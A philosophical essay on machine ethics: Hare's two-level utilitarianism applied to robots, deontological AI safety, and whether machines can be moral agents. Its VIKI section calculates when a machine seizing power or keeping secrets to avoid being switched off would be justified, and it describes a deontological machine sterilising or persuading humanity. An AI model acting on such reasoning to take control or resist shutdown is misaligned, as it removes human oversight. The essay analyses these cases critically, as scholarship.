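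Hare distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles from our upbringing, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, we choose those principles and decide what to do when they conflict. Suppose a father has promised his children a picnic, but a lifelong friend arrives from Australia for one afternoon and wants to see Oxford. The father has to think critically, and may decide to break the promise. He will still feel bad about it, and Hare thinks he should, because someone who could break promises without feeling bad would be a worse person. Hare therefore rejects the term "rules of thumb" for these principles, since an engineer feels no guilt about ignoring a rule of thumb.

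Hare argues that critical thinking is utilitarian because moral judgments are universal. If I judge that someone should act in a certain way, I must judge the same in every exactly similar situation, including those in which I am one of the other people. He infers that I can accept only judgments that do the best, all in all, for everyone involved. The London Review of Books' *Moral Thinking*, a review of his later book, explains that he wanted to derive this result from the logic of moral concepts, without moral intuitions.

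That is a lot to derive from logic. Rawls would also object that the archangel, by imagining himself in each position in turn, treats everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. This objection applies even if his lack of human weaknesses protects him from the integrity objection.

Hare recommends that ordinary people mostly follow principles, for reasons much like Hooker's: we often lack the time to think critically, and we easily "cook" our reasoning to suit ourselves. He warns against rejecting a principle because of unusual cases. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, it is rational to wear one, even though a driver without one might occasionally be thrown clear of a burning car. But if the added harm in the 5 per cent were more than 19 times as great as the benefit in the other 95, we should leave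 the belt off.

### How close is close enough?

Hare doesn't think philosophy can settle when we should trust our own calculations, because that depends on our abilities. People who overestimate theirs risk becoming what he calls fallen archangels. We can, however, work out how accurate a machine would have to be in a particular job.

Suppose a hospital robot may not give a certain drug without a nurse's signature. On one night in 100, no nurse can come in time, and breaking the rule would do 10 units of good. On each of the other 99, breaking it would do 50 units of harm on average. Suppose also that a robot that calculates the consequences for itself recognises 90 per cent of the exceptions, so it gains an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9 units over 100 nights. If it wrongly breaks the rule on a fraction f of the ordinary nights, it loses 99 × 50 × f = 4,950f units. Calculating is better than always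 following the rule only if f is below about 0.0018, or one ordinary night in 550.

The robot can be far from an archangel and still pass this test, as long as it almost never makes the harmful mistake. The standard is lower where exceptions are common or mistakes do little harm. A robot with no self-interest can still have biased estimates. If it compares thousands of options using slightly inaccurate estimates, it will often have overestimated the benefits of the option it ranks highest.

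In 2020, the philosopher William Bauer proposed a machine with both of Hare's levels. It first looks for a rule that covers the situation. If there is none, and it has enough time and information, it calculates which act would produce the most happiness and can use the result to build new rules. HedonMed, the imaginary care robot, calculates first and uses rules when it can't. Bauer's order seems safer for a machine that is mediocre at calculating, because its calculations can't override a good rule.

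Bauer offered his design as an alternative to Don Howard and Ioan Muntean's virtuous machine, which learns good dispositions from examples. He argued that stored rules can serve much the same purpose, because a virtue is also a settled tendency to act in a certain way in certain conditions. In *Moral Challenges for Bauer’s Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (artificial moral agent), Serafimova replies that both models raise crucial problems, which she traces to the complex relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning.

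In Hare's account, guilt makes people reluctant to break a good principle even when they have talked themselves into an exception. A machine without guilt needs something else to protect its rules. *Moral machines* (2020) argues that we can be sure human-level AI is safe only if it has something like virtue or moral character. For the hospital robot, though, a locked rule might be enough.

A criticism of Hare's own theory may be harder for Bauer to answer. McDonough (1992) argues in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, and that we often have no ready-made rule, so we must think critically very frequently. If the same is true of machines, Bauer's calculator would run often, and a single miscalculation could become a rule the machine applied thousands of times. People could review each new rule before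 the machine adopted it. The machine would then be partly a prole, which is appropriate if its critical thinking is worse than people's.

### When a utilitarian should condemn VIKI

VIKI's forecast is right because the writers made it right. A real computer's forecast might not be. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 if people survive in freedom, 60 if they survive under competent machine rule, 0 if they die out, and −40 if machine rule goes badly wrong and nobody can end it. Let p be the probability that people will destroy themselves if VIKI leaves them alone, and q the probability that her takeover goes badly wrong. The expected utilities are:

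Leave people free: 100(1 − p)

Seize power: 60(1 − q) − 40q = 60 − 100q

Seizing power is better only if p is greater than 0.4 + q. In the film, p is 1 and q is 0, so seizing power wins by 60 to 0 and a utilitarian has to approve of it.

In reality, p depends on how often computers like VIKI raise false alarms. Suppose that for every 10 computers watching over a species that is about to destroy itself, 1,000 watch over a species that is not. They detect every real danger and raise a false alarm in 2 per cent of safe cases. That makes 10 true alarms and 20 false ones, so when VIKI concludes that humanity is doomed, p is only one third.

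| Situation | Leave people free | Seize power |
|---|---|---|
| The film: p = 1, q = 0 | 0 | 60 |
| After an alarm: p = 1/3, q = 0 | 67 | 60 |
| After an alarm, with a riskier takeover: p = 1/3, q = 0.2 | 67 | 40 |
| After a much more reliable alarm: p = 0.9, q = 0.2 | 10 | 40 |

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) uses similar reasoning about a system that wants to kill millions of innocent people. Before we learn what the system wants, we should think it much more likely that it is faulty than that we would want it to kill them. If we then learn that it wants to, we should conclude that it is faulty.

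Even in the last row of the table, VIKI shouldn't necessarily seize power at once. Suppose she could publish her evidence and spend a year checking it, with a 5 per cent chance that a real catastrophe would strike first. If the alarm is false, people stay free, which contributes 0.1 × 100 = 10. If it is true, she usually still has time to take over, which contributes 0.9 × 0.95 × 40 = 34.2. The total is 44.2, compared with 40 for seizing power immediately. Waiting is better because it lets her avoid a permanent takeover if the alarm is false.

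This result would reverse if more than about one in six real catastrophes struck during the year. It would also reverse if people were likely to respond to VIKI's warning by switching her off, which would give her the same reason for secrecy that HedonMed has. Someone who believes in a right not to be ruled by a machine can condemn the seizure without knowing any of these numbers.

### Would a deontological machine be safer?

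D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that giving a machine strict rules against harming people need not make it safer. He distinguishes a morally aligned system, which follows a plausible set of moral rules, from a safe one, which doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans. He grants that standard consequentialist systems would take dangerous actions whenever doing so maximised expected utility, but he thinks that several popular forms of deontology also carry risks.

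Many deontologists hold that our reasons against harming people are much stronger than our reasons for benefiting them. A total utilitarian would give a score of 40 to having a child whose life will contain 70 units of good and 30 of bad. But if harms count ten times as much as benefits, the score is 70 − 300 = −230, so having the child is wrong. The philosopher David Benatar, who defends a related view, accepts that human extinction would be for the best.

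Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill extend the reasoning to nearly everything we do. Delaying a driver by a minute may slightly change when couples conceive, and therefore which people will exist. Whoever caused the delay then helps cause all the harms in those people's lives, and may have a duty to do as little as possible. They meant this as a challenge to deontologists and did not recommend inactivity.

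A machine that accepted these conclusions might simply refuse to help, since most deontologists think that an agent must avoid wrongdoing itself, not minimise everyone's. D’Alessandro describes two ways in which it could still be dangerous:

- It might expect people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, perhaps 10²³. Some deontologists think we should break a rule now if that is the only way to stop ourselves from breaking it more often later. The machine could then disable or sterilise the 10¹⁰ people alive today to prevent its own greater wrong.
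- It might persuade people to stop having children. Few deontologists would forbid honest persuasion, and a superhumanly persuasive machine might have to convince only a few leaders.

Other versions have similar problems. Some contractualists, who base morality on principles that people could reasonably accept, argue that having a child imposes serious harms on someone who cannot consent. Some deontologists deny that more deaths are worse than fewer, and would toss a coin to decide between them. Even weighting the coin by the number of lives at stake would result in human extinction rather than the death of half the population one time in three.

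These arguments show that rules against harm don't guarantee safety, but not that deontological machines would be as dangerous as utilitarian ones. The argument about births applies only if the machine weights harms very heavily, extends that weighting to births, and finds a permissible way to stop them. D'Alessandro himself accepts Charlotte Unruh's reply to the argument for inactivity, which is that causing harm is no worse than allowing it if the act doesn't raise anyone's risk beforehand. Designers could also make harms count only twice as much as benefits, so that the child's life would score 70 − (2 × 30) = 10. D'Alessandro worries that this begins to look like consequentialism, but that may not matter to a designer who mainly wants a safe machine.

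He would put safety before moral alignment when the risk of catastrophe is great enough, partly because we can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse extinction. A utilitarian can accept that reason. Another reason comes from Williams, who imagined wise and benevolent aliens concluding that their part of the universe would be better without us. Williams thought we would be right to resist them out of loyalty to humanity, even if they were impartially correct. A utilitarian can't accept such loyalty as a basic reason, though she might doubt that the aliens had calculated correctly.

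Barrington recommends absolute constraints for AI systems, such as a ban on mass killing and a duty not to interfere with an off switch. But as D'Alessandro explains, nearly every act has some chance of killing someone, so a ban on all such risks would prevent the machine from acting at all. To avoid this, Barrington proposes calculating the expected violation and rounding it. If the machine rounds to the nearest tenth of a killing, a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person becomes zero, and the machine can decide on other grounds. The same risk of killing a billion people is 1,000 expected killings, which does not round to zero.

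Rounding expected killings has odd effects. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, aiming a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If that chamber is in place, firing will kill Amber but prevent many other deaths. Otherwise, firing will only frighten her. If Ronnie knows whether the chamber in place is loaded, he should not fire in either case. But if he doesn't know, the 0.01 expected killings can round to zero, and the lives he might save then give him a reason to fire. Barrington accepts this result but denies that machines that round this way would behave irrationally.

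The more serious danger is that VIKI could seize power in small steps, each with a risk that rounds to zero. To prevent this, Barrington proposes allowing less new risk as past risk accumulates. Any such rule needs careful wording. In discussing an earlier draft with readers, D'Alessandro agreed that powerful systems would be prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering".

A constraint against seizing power has a drawback even if it works perfectly, because VIKI would then stand by while humanity destroyed itself. A utilitarian can still have good reason to install it. With the 30 alarms from the earlier example and a 20 per cent chance that a takeover goes badly wrong, the total value is 30 × 40 = 1,200 if every computer seizes power. If none does, 10 species die out but 20 stay free, for a total of 2,000. The constraint stops being worthwhile if the false-alarm rate falls below about 0.7 per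 cent. A utilitarian would then want to remove it, but a deontologist who believes that people have a right to govern themselves might not.

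## Whether these systems are moral agents

An engineer can forbid a machine to seize power, or rank its acts by their consequences, without deciding whether the machine can do wrong. One can rank the effects of almost anything. On any utilitarian measure, it is better for a hurricane to turn out to sea and kill nobody than to cross a city, where it may kill hundreds, but nobody concludes from this that the hurricane has a moral duty to turn.

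For a utilitarian, an act is wrong if the agent could have done something better, so wrongdoing requires an agent with options. A hurricane has no options, whereas the rescue robot had about 30 possible moves to compare. Physics governs both, but only the robot's path depends on comparing alternatives. If a programmer had changed the score for falling into the hole, the robot would have gone somewhere else.

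One could object that the programmers made the program's choices. Misselhorn responds in *Artificial Moral Agents* with the example of AlphaGo, which beat some of the world's best players at the board game Go. Its programmers could not have beaten those players, and they could not foresee every move it made. So they didn't choose each move, but this doesn't show that a program can do wrong, since the roll of a die is also unpredictable and a die can't do wrong.

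### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, sorts agents into four kinds:

| Kind | Description | Moor's example | Another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have good or bad effects, intended or not | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | A game-playing program that learns only from its own payoff |
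| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations into it | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | A delivery robot with a fixed braking rule |
| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information and works out what to do in varied situations | Asimov's fictional robots | A language model, arguably |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | No known machine |

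An agent's place in the order does not depend on how much good it does. Moor mentions the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, which reduce the need for slave boys as jockeys. These robots are only impact agents, but a utilitarian might well prefer them to a program that reasons well about slavery.

JEREMY, the advice program, is perhaps halfway between an implicit and an explicit ethical agent, a difference Moor thinks may be a matter of degree. Like an explicit agent, it applies a general principle to any act its user types in, and Moor allows such agents to be advisers as well as robots. But an explicit agent also identifies the ethical information in a situation, and Ruth had to do that for JEREMY when she remembered Mr Hale downstairs.

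Misselhorn describes another scheme, from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, that rates a machine's autonomy and its sensitivity to ethical considerations separately. MedEthEx, the later program by JEREMY's makers, has high sensitivity and little or no autonomy, while an autopilot is roughly the reverse. Their scheme seems a better way to describe advice programs.

Winfield, writing on Robohub, classes his own rescue robot as an explicit agent because it predicts the results of its possible moves and applies safety rules to them. He also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it can't depart from its rules or justify what it did. "Explicit" seems generous, since Moor had in mind agents that handle a variety of situations, and this robot handles only the case of people walking towards a hole.

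A language model handles far more situations than JEREMY or the robot, and it can now produce fluent explanations of its verdicts. Winfield treated the ability to account for one's choices as a mark of full ethical agents, and in 2015 he thought a machine would almost certainly need near-human intelligence to be one. These abilities make language models better candidates for explicit agency than the earlier systems, but they don't provide the consciousness and free will that Moor requires of full agents.

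Moor expected a robot's justifications to be the best evidence of its competence. Justifications are weaker evidence when the system has learned from a vast number of human ones, especially if relabelling the options can change its verdict.

Some philosophers think Moor uses the word "agent" too freely. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. Misselhorn doubts only that impact agents and implicit agents, whose moral qualities come entirely from their use or design, are agents. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) merges explicit agents with full ones because she thinks recognising ethical problems and responding adequately to them requires feeling.

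Moor replies that a chess program plays chess without being conscious, so a robot could do ethics if it received the right information and processed it well. The comparison is fair if ethics consists only of making good decisions. Checkmate doesn't depend on what goes on inside the player, but Véliz disputes that moral action works the same way.

### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend what they call "mind-less morality". Their argument has roughly these steps:

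1. Whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features we use to describe it.
2. At a given level, an agent is interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state).
3. An agent is a moral agent if it can perform actions for good or evil.
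4. Some artificial systems meet these conditions.

It follows that some artificial systems are moral agents, even if they have no free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi and Sanders accept that animals and organisations can be moral agents too.

The conditions give odd results for the machines in earlier sections, if we describe each machine by its program.

| System | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
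|---|---|---|---|
| JEREMY | Yes | No | No |
| Rescue robot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selfish learner in the prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rescue robot fails Floridi and Sanders's test for moral agency because its scoring rule never changes, while the selfish learner passes because it revises its strategy as payoffs arrive. A program that has learned only to exploit others would therefore be a better candidate for moral agency than one that saves them. Floridi and Sanders can accept this because their definition of a moral agent includes agents that do evil.

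Their first premise is more problematic. An observer who can't see the robot's program might see its changes of direction as changes in its rules, so the robot could become a moral agent when its maker hid the code. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter on their work, objects to using levels of abstraction and these three criteria to characterise systems as moral agents. The best reply is probably that we should choose a level to suit our purpose. An accident investigator, for example, needs one at which the robot's rules are visible.

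Floridi and Sanders call an agent good if all its actions respect a threshold and evil if any action violates it. For example, the threshold for a self-driving car might be a risk of 0.005 per trip. A car that imposes a risk of 0.0049 on each of 1,000 trips would be good, and one that imposes 0.001 on 999 trips and 0.006 on one would be evil. But the risks total 4.9 for the first car and about 1 for the second, so the evil car does about a fifth as much expected harm. A utilitarian would need a threshold that applied to the total.

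Véliz's more basic objection is that calling something a moral agent already means that we can hold it responsible. Without responsibility, she argues, the term means only "source of harm". A tornado causes harm and moves without human help, but it is not a moral agent.

Floridi and Sanders can answer the point about tornadoes, since a tornado doesn't revise its own rules. But a spam filter does revise its rules, and few people would call it evil for deleting a job offer. Their definition identifies machines that can start doing harm without anybody telling them to. Regulators need a term for such machines, though "moral agent" may be the wrong one.

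Véliz also worries that the word will help people escape blame. She describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. If the public condemned the algorithm, the college could keep the fees and blame its software. Floridi and Sanders separate morality from responsibility, so on their view an evil algorithm would not excuse the college, but the public might not remember the distinction.

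### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, the source of the strict definition in the first section, makes consciousness a condition of moral agency. The core of the argument is short:

1. A moral agent must be able to deliberate and to understand.
2. Deliberation and understanding require consciousness.
3. A machine without consciousness is therefore not a moral agent.

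Véliz asks for sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and gives a fuller account of what it contributes:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that feels can value things.
4. We have no good evidence that any algorithm feels.

Véliz illustrates this with a moral zombie, which behaves exactly as a person does but has no experiences. Someone tells the zombie that it is standing on their foot and hurting them, and it steps off. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason they gave, because it has never felt pain. She doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but it must have felt some pain of its own.

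*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) gives the most thorough reply, arguing that a being without experiences could have all four capacities that moral agency requires. It could act intentionally, because beliefs, desires and intentions need not feel like anything. When someone wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, for example, having that desire doesn't feel like anything.

A machine could also have moral concepts. We have a first-person concept of pain and a third-person one, which we use whenever we think about somebody else's pain. A machine could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad. Semler compares such a machine to a blind person, who can learn that blue calms people and why, and who surely has the concept of a colour even though she has never seen one.

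The other two capacities are responding to moral reasons and understanding them. If a machine believes it is right to help a stranger, wants to do what is right, and helps for that reason, it has acted for a moral reason. Semler tests understanding with a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, none of which obviously requires feeling. They include following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, restating it in one's own words, and reaching the right verdict in a similar but not identical case.

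This is a strong answer to Himma's second premise, but it is less decisive against the claim that only feeling beings can value things. Thea wants the marker so that she can share her knowledge, and she may want to share her knowledge for some further purpose. Semler admits that this chain of desires might end in a feeling of fulfilment, but doubts that the feeling is part of the desire. Véliz can ask why the last item in the chain should count as a desire if nothing matters to the being that has it.

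Véliz and Semler both appeal to Hume. Véliz follows him in holding that beliefs cannot move us to act without passions, which she takes to be feelings. Semler uses a modern Humean account on which a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not anyone feels it. Much of the dispute about sentience depends on whether a desire has to be felt, and experiments on machines can't settle that.

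Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. They can talk about morality, but they lack guilt and sympathy and so fail to appreciate it. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. The example also supports a sentience requirement less than it seems to, because psychopaths feel pleasure and pain. If they are not moral agents, it is because they lack moral emotion, and we would need a separate argument that no unfeeling system could have a substitute for it.

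A different objection is that we can't check who is conscious. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, raises this problem against any account that requires inner states. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, discusses a similar argument that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. Gudmunsen considers the replies that we may know other humans are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to verify, and tries to answer both by restricting the argument to non-humans.

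The restriction deals with the first reply but doesn't seem to deal with the second. Whether a coin is genuine depends on who minted it, even if no one can ever detect the forgery. The argument does show that a consciousness test would be of little use to a court or a regulator, which is a practical reason to look for other tests.

### Acting wrongly without being responsible

Perhaps "moral agent" covers two different things. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis, distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose acts can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, whom we can properly hold responsible. In outline:

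1. Whether an act was wrong and whether someone is responsible for it are separate questions.
2. A being could have what it takes to act wrongly and lack what it takes to be responsible.
3. There could therefore be wrong acts by beings that are never responsible for anything.

Véliz would reject the second step, because she defines a moral agent as a being that is responsible for its moral actions. Alice did wrong blamelessly when she bought the runaway's bus ticket, but her case doesn't establish the step. She is a normal adult who is responsible for many other things, so the case shows only that a responsible being can be blameless on one occasion.

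A young child is a better example. A four-year-old who pushes his brother off a wall has done something wrong, and his parents tell him so, but hardly anyone would hold him responsible the way they would an adult. The example isn't perfect either, because his parents tell him this partly to help him become responsible.

Act utilitarians can easily separate wrongness from blame because their criterion of rightness doesn't involve blame. If the delivery robot had options, they can say it acted wrongly when it braked and risked the honey jars, whatever we think about its mind.

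Semler requires more than this for moral agency. He argues in his thesis that existing language models and reinforcement learners can't act intentionally because they lack mental states, and that they have only minimal moral competence. They would then be neither kind of moral agent, though Semler thinks future systems could be.

A utilitarian can call the braking wrong without disagreeing much with Semler. We call an act wrong partly to tell the agent not to do it again, and the robot can't understand that. The criticism is useful only to the engineer, who can change the rule. A machine that could understand the criticism and act on it would be more like the child.

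Separating wrong acts from responsible agents also allows for responsibility gaps, in which something acts wrongly and nobody is responsible. Tollon expects cases in which no human is morally responsible but a machine may be, whether or not we can punish it. For a utilitarian, such gaps matter mainly because of their effects. Even if no one can foresee what a learning robot will do, making its manufacturer pay for any damage can lead the manufacturer to test it for longer.

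Semler concludes that delegating moral decisions to current systems is wrong even if they are accurate, because it replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. Utilitarians will find this hard to accept. Moor, by contrast, suggests that after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, robots might distribute aid more competently and fairly than people. If a program got water to 950 of 1,000 families in time and officials got it to 900, leaving the decision to the officials would mean 50 more families didn't get water in time. Moor does allow that competence is not always enough, since you could reasonably want to choose your own dinner even if a robot knew what you should have.

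### Blame as a way of preventing harm

Utilitarians can judge blame by its consequences, like any other act, rather than by what the person blamed deserves. J. J. C. Smart defended a view of this kind. Blaming someone may make her more careful and warn others, but it also causes her some distress.

The view explains ordinary excuses quite well. Nina drives a forklift in a warehouse and knocks over a shelf because she was looking at her phone. Blaming her will probably make her put the phone away. If she had knocked it over during a seizure, blaming her would not prevent another seizure, and we wouldn't blame her.

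A driverless forklift that knocks over a shelf can't suffer, but an engineer can correct its software. The table also includes a shelf that fell because of a loose bolt. The figures are invented.

| Response | Future harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame Nina | 12 | 5, for her distress | 7 |
| Correct the driverless forklift | 18 | 1, for the engineer's time | 17 |
| Tighten the bolt | 6 | 1, for the mechanic's time | 5 |

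Something can't be responsible just because responding to what it did has good effects. By that test, the driverless forklift would be more responsible than Nina, and the shelf would be responsible too. The obvious fix is to count a response as blame only if it works through the agent's understanding of what it did wrong. Nina can see that she endangered her colleagues, and may then also stop blocking the fire exit, even though nobody mentioned it. The engineer's correction changes the forklift without explaining anything to it.

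The narrower account still includes Nina and excludes the shelf and the forklift. But it now depends largely on understanding, and the good effects explain only why understanding is worth appealing to. A language model is a less clear case than the forklift. If a user tells it that its advice endangered a patient and explains why, it may give better advice for the rest of the conversation, including on points the user didn't raise, which looks more like persuasion than like tightening a bolt.

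Another difficulty arises if Nina causes the accident on the afternoon she retires. Blaming her won't make the warehouse safer, at least if nobody else hears of it, yet she seems just as responsible as if she were coming back on Monday. A utilitarian can say she is blameworthy because blame would normally improve people with her kind of carelessness, even if blaming her now would achieve nothing. This is plausible for Nina, but only because it again appeals to what she is like rather than to what the blame will do.

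If wrongdoers deserve to suffer, a forklift that cannot feel can never get what it deserves. Véliz says that locking up a robot would be "mere staging", because only a being that values freedom can lose anything by it. For a utilitarian, by contrast, Nina's distress was always bad, so a machine that can be corrected without pain is an improvement. Semler similarly says that it makes no sense to praise an unfeeling agent to make it happy, though the agent could still be praiseworthy for having acted on a moral reason.

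Moor proposes that when robots go wrong, we could hold them "causally responsible", which is a modest claim, and simply repair them so that they act better in future. This kind of control seems to be all we need for the driverless forklift. The effects-based account misleads only when someone treats a successful repair as evidence that the forklift was to blame.

Cross (2015), in *Can Morality Be Computed?*, starts instead from people's reactions to machines. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, she argues that if we came to feel gratitude and resentment towards machines as we do towards one another, we would be treating them as morally responsible, and could hardly do otherwise. But as Tollon notes, when we get angry with our phones, we recognise on reflection that the anger is unreasonable, so having the reaction can't be enough to show that a machine is responsible. The experiments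 on blame support this conclusion, since how much people blamed machines varied with the wording of the story.

A utilitarian can therefore explain well why we should go on blaming people, and can give good advice about machines that go wrong, but she has no explanation of responsibility that covers both. The effects of blaming a person depend on that person's capacity to understand, which responsibility seems to require anyway. Weighing the effects in the same way supports controlling a faulty forklift, but we can describe that as control without using the idea of responsibility.

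### Reasons and numbers

On the standard theory that Misselhorn describes, a reason for acting combines a belief with a pro-attitude, which is a favourable attitude towards bringing something about, such as a desire. A utilitarian might donate because they judge that maximising pleasure is good and believe that the donation will do this. The rescue robot has rough counterparts of both, since it predicts that a move will keep the person out of the hole and its rule favours moves with low danger scores.

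A critic will say that the robot favours the low score and has no attitude to the person. A person with a low danger score is usually safe, so we have to look at cases where the score is wrong. If a fault made every danger score read 0, the robot would drive on to its destination while the person fell in. A human utilitarian who relied on a charity's false reports might do no better. But she would regard her donations as a failure once she discovered the truth, whereas nothing in the robot's program distinguishes a person who is safe from one who merely has a low score.

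Other designs come closer to being moral agents. Russell's proposed machine is uncertain what people want, so it could have reason to ask its owner about a reading that looked wrong. "It only maximises a number" fairly describes the rescue robot and a learner that pursues its reward signal, but the number can also be an estimate of something else that the agent is trying to get right.

Who chose the goal does not seem to explain the difference between a robot and a human utilitarian. Engineers chose the robot's goal, but parents, teachers and evolution did much to shape the human's, and someone brought up as a utilitarian can still act for moral reasons. Gudmunsen gives origins more weight, and argues that designed systems are generally not autonomous enough to be responsible. Many also depend on moral deference, meaning that they adopt someone else's moral judgments.

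Moral agency seems to depend more on what a person can do with a principle than on where she got it. The Andersons and Armen gave up hedonistic act utilitarianism partly because of what it implies about killing one person to save five. JEREMY reaches the same conclusion but can't treat it as a reason to doubt the formula. In Véliz's example, a killer robot can't reflect on the effects of its killing and become a pacifist.

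That contrast between people and machines was clearer in 2021, when Véliz wrote that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. A language model can state the objection about the five, and it often changes its answer when a user argues with it. This is some evidence that it is sensitive to reasons, but it may also change its answer because the user sounds annoyed.

Semler's more demanding test is whether the agent would have decided differently if the morally relevant facts had been different. Someone dividing money between two people, for example, should change her mind if she learns that one of them stole from the other. A model does well on this test if its decision depends on the theft and not on the order of the names or the labels on the options. People are also sensitive to wording, so an occasional failure shouldn't disqualify a model.

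A human utilitarian differs in kind from JEREMY because she can reject the theory she applies. How she differs from a language model is harder to say. The only difference may be that she responds to reasons more reliably. But if Véliz is right that valuing requires feeling, and the model feels nothing, then she differs in kind from the model too, and improving its performance would not change that.

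### A standpoint that isn't human

Gudmunsen gives an unusual reason for wanting artificial moral agents, which is that they might help us correct biases all humans share. A person can correct her own biases by talking to others, but not the ones everyone has. Agents with a different nature could provide a comparison, and might show which parts of our moral theories are true and which reflect only the kind of animal we are.

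Philosophers already do something similar with imaginary agents. Grau used VIKI to show that the integrity objection to utilitarianism depends on what the agent is like, while Rawls's objection doesn't. That distinction is useful in human ethics too. An actual artificial agent could raise objections that no philosopher had thought of.

When current systems agree with us, their agreement is not independent evidence for our moral views, because JEREMY's formula came from Bentham and language models learn from human writing. Gudmunsen recognises this problem and proposes letting artificial organisms evolve instead of designing their values. Such organisms might come to respond to at least some moral reasons without taking them from us.

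Evolution also influences the answer, though. The self-interested learners settled on generous tit-for-tat because of the payoffs and how fast each of them learned. If evolved agents cared about everyone equally, we would want to know whether impartiality had merely helped them survive. The same doubt applies to human morality, which also evolved. Agreement between agents would be more impressive if they came from very different environments.

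Disagreement would be harder to interpret. Suppose an evolved agent saw nothing wrong with breaking promises to the dead. It might have avoided a human superstition, or it might have missed a real obligation. We would check its judgment against our own, but we would learn nothing from it if we trusted it only where it agreed with us.

A partial solution is to test an agent first on moral questions whose answers aren't in doubt. If it understood why torture is wrong, explained the reasons and applied them to unfamiliar cases, its view on a less certain question, such as whether we must keep promises to the dead, would deserve some attention. It would need to explain that view too, because the agent is so unlike us that we couldn't tell from a bare verdict whether it had found an insight or made an error.
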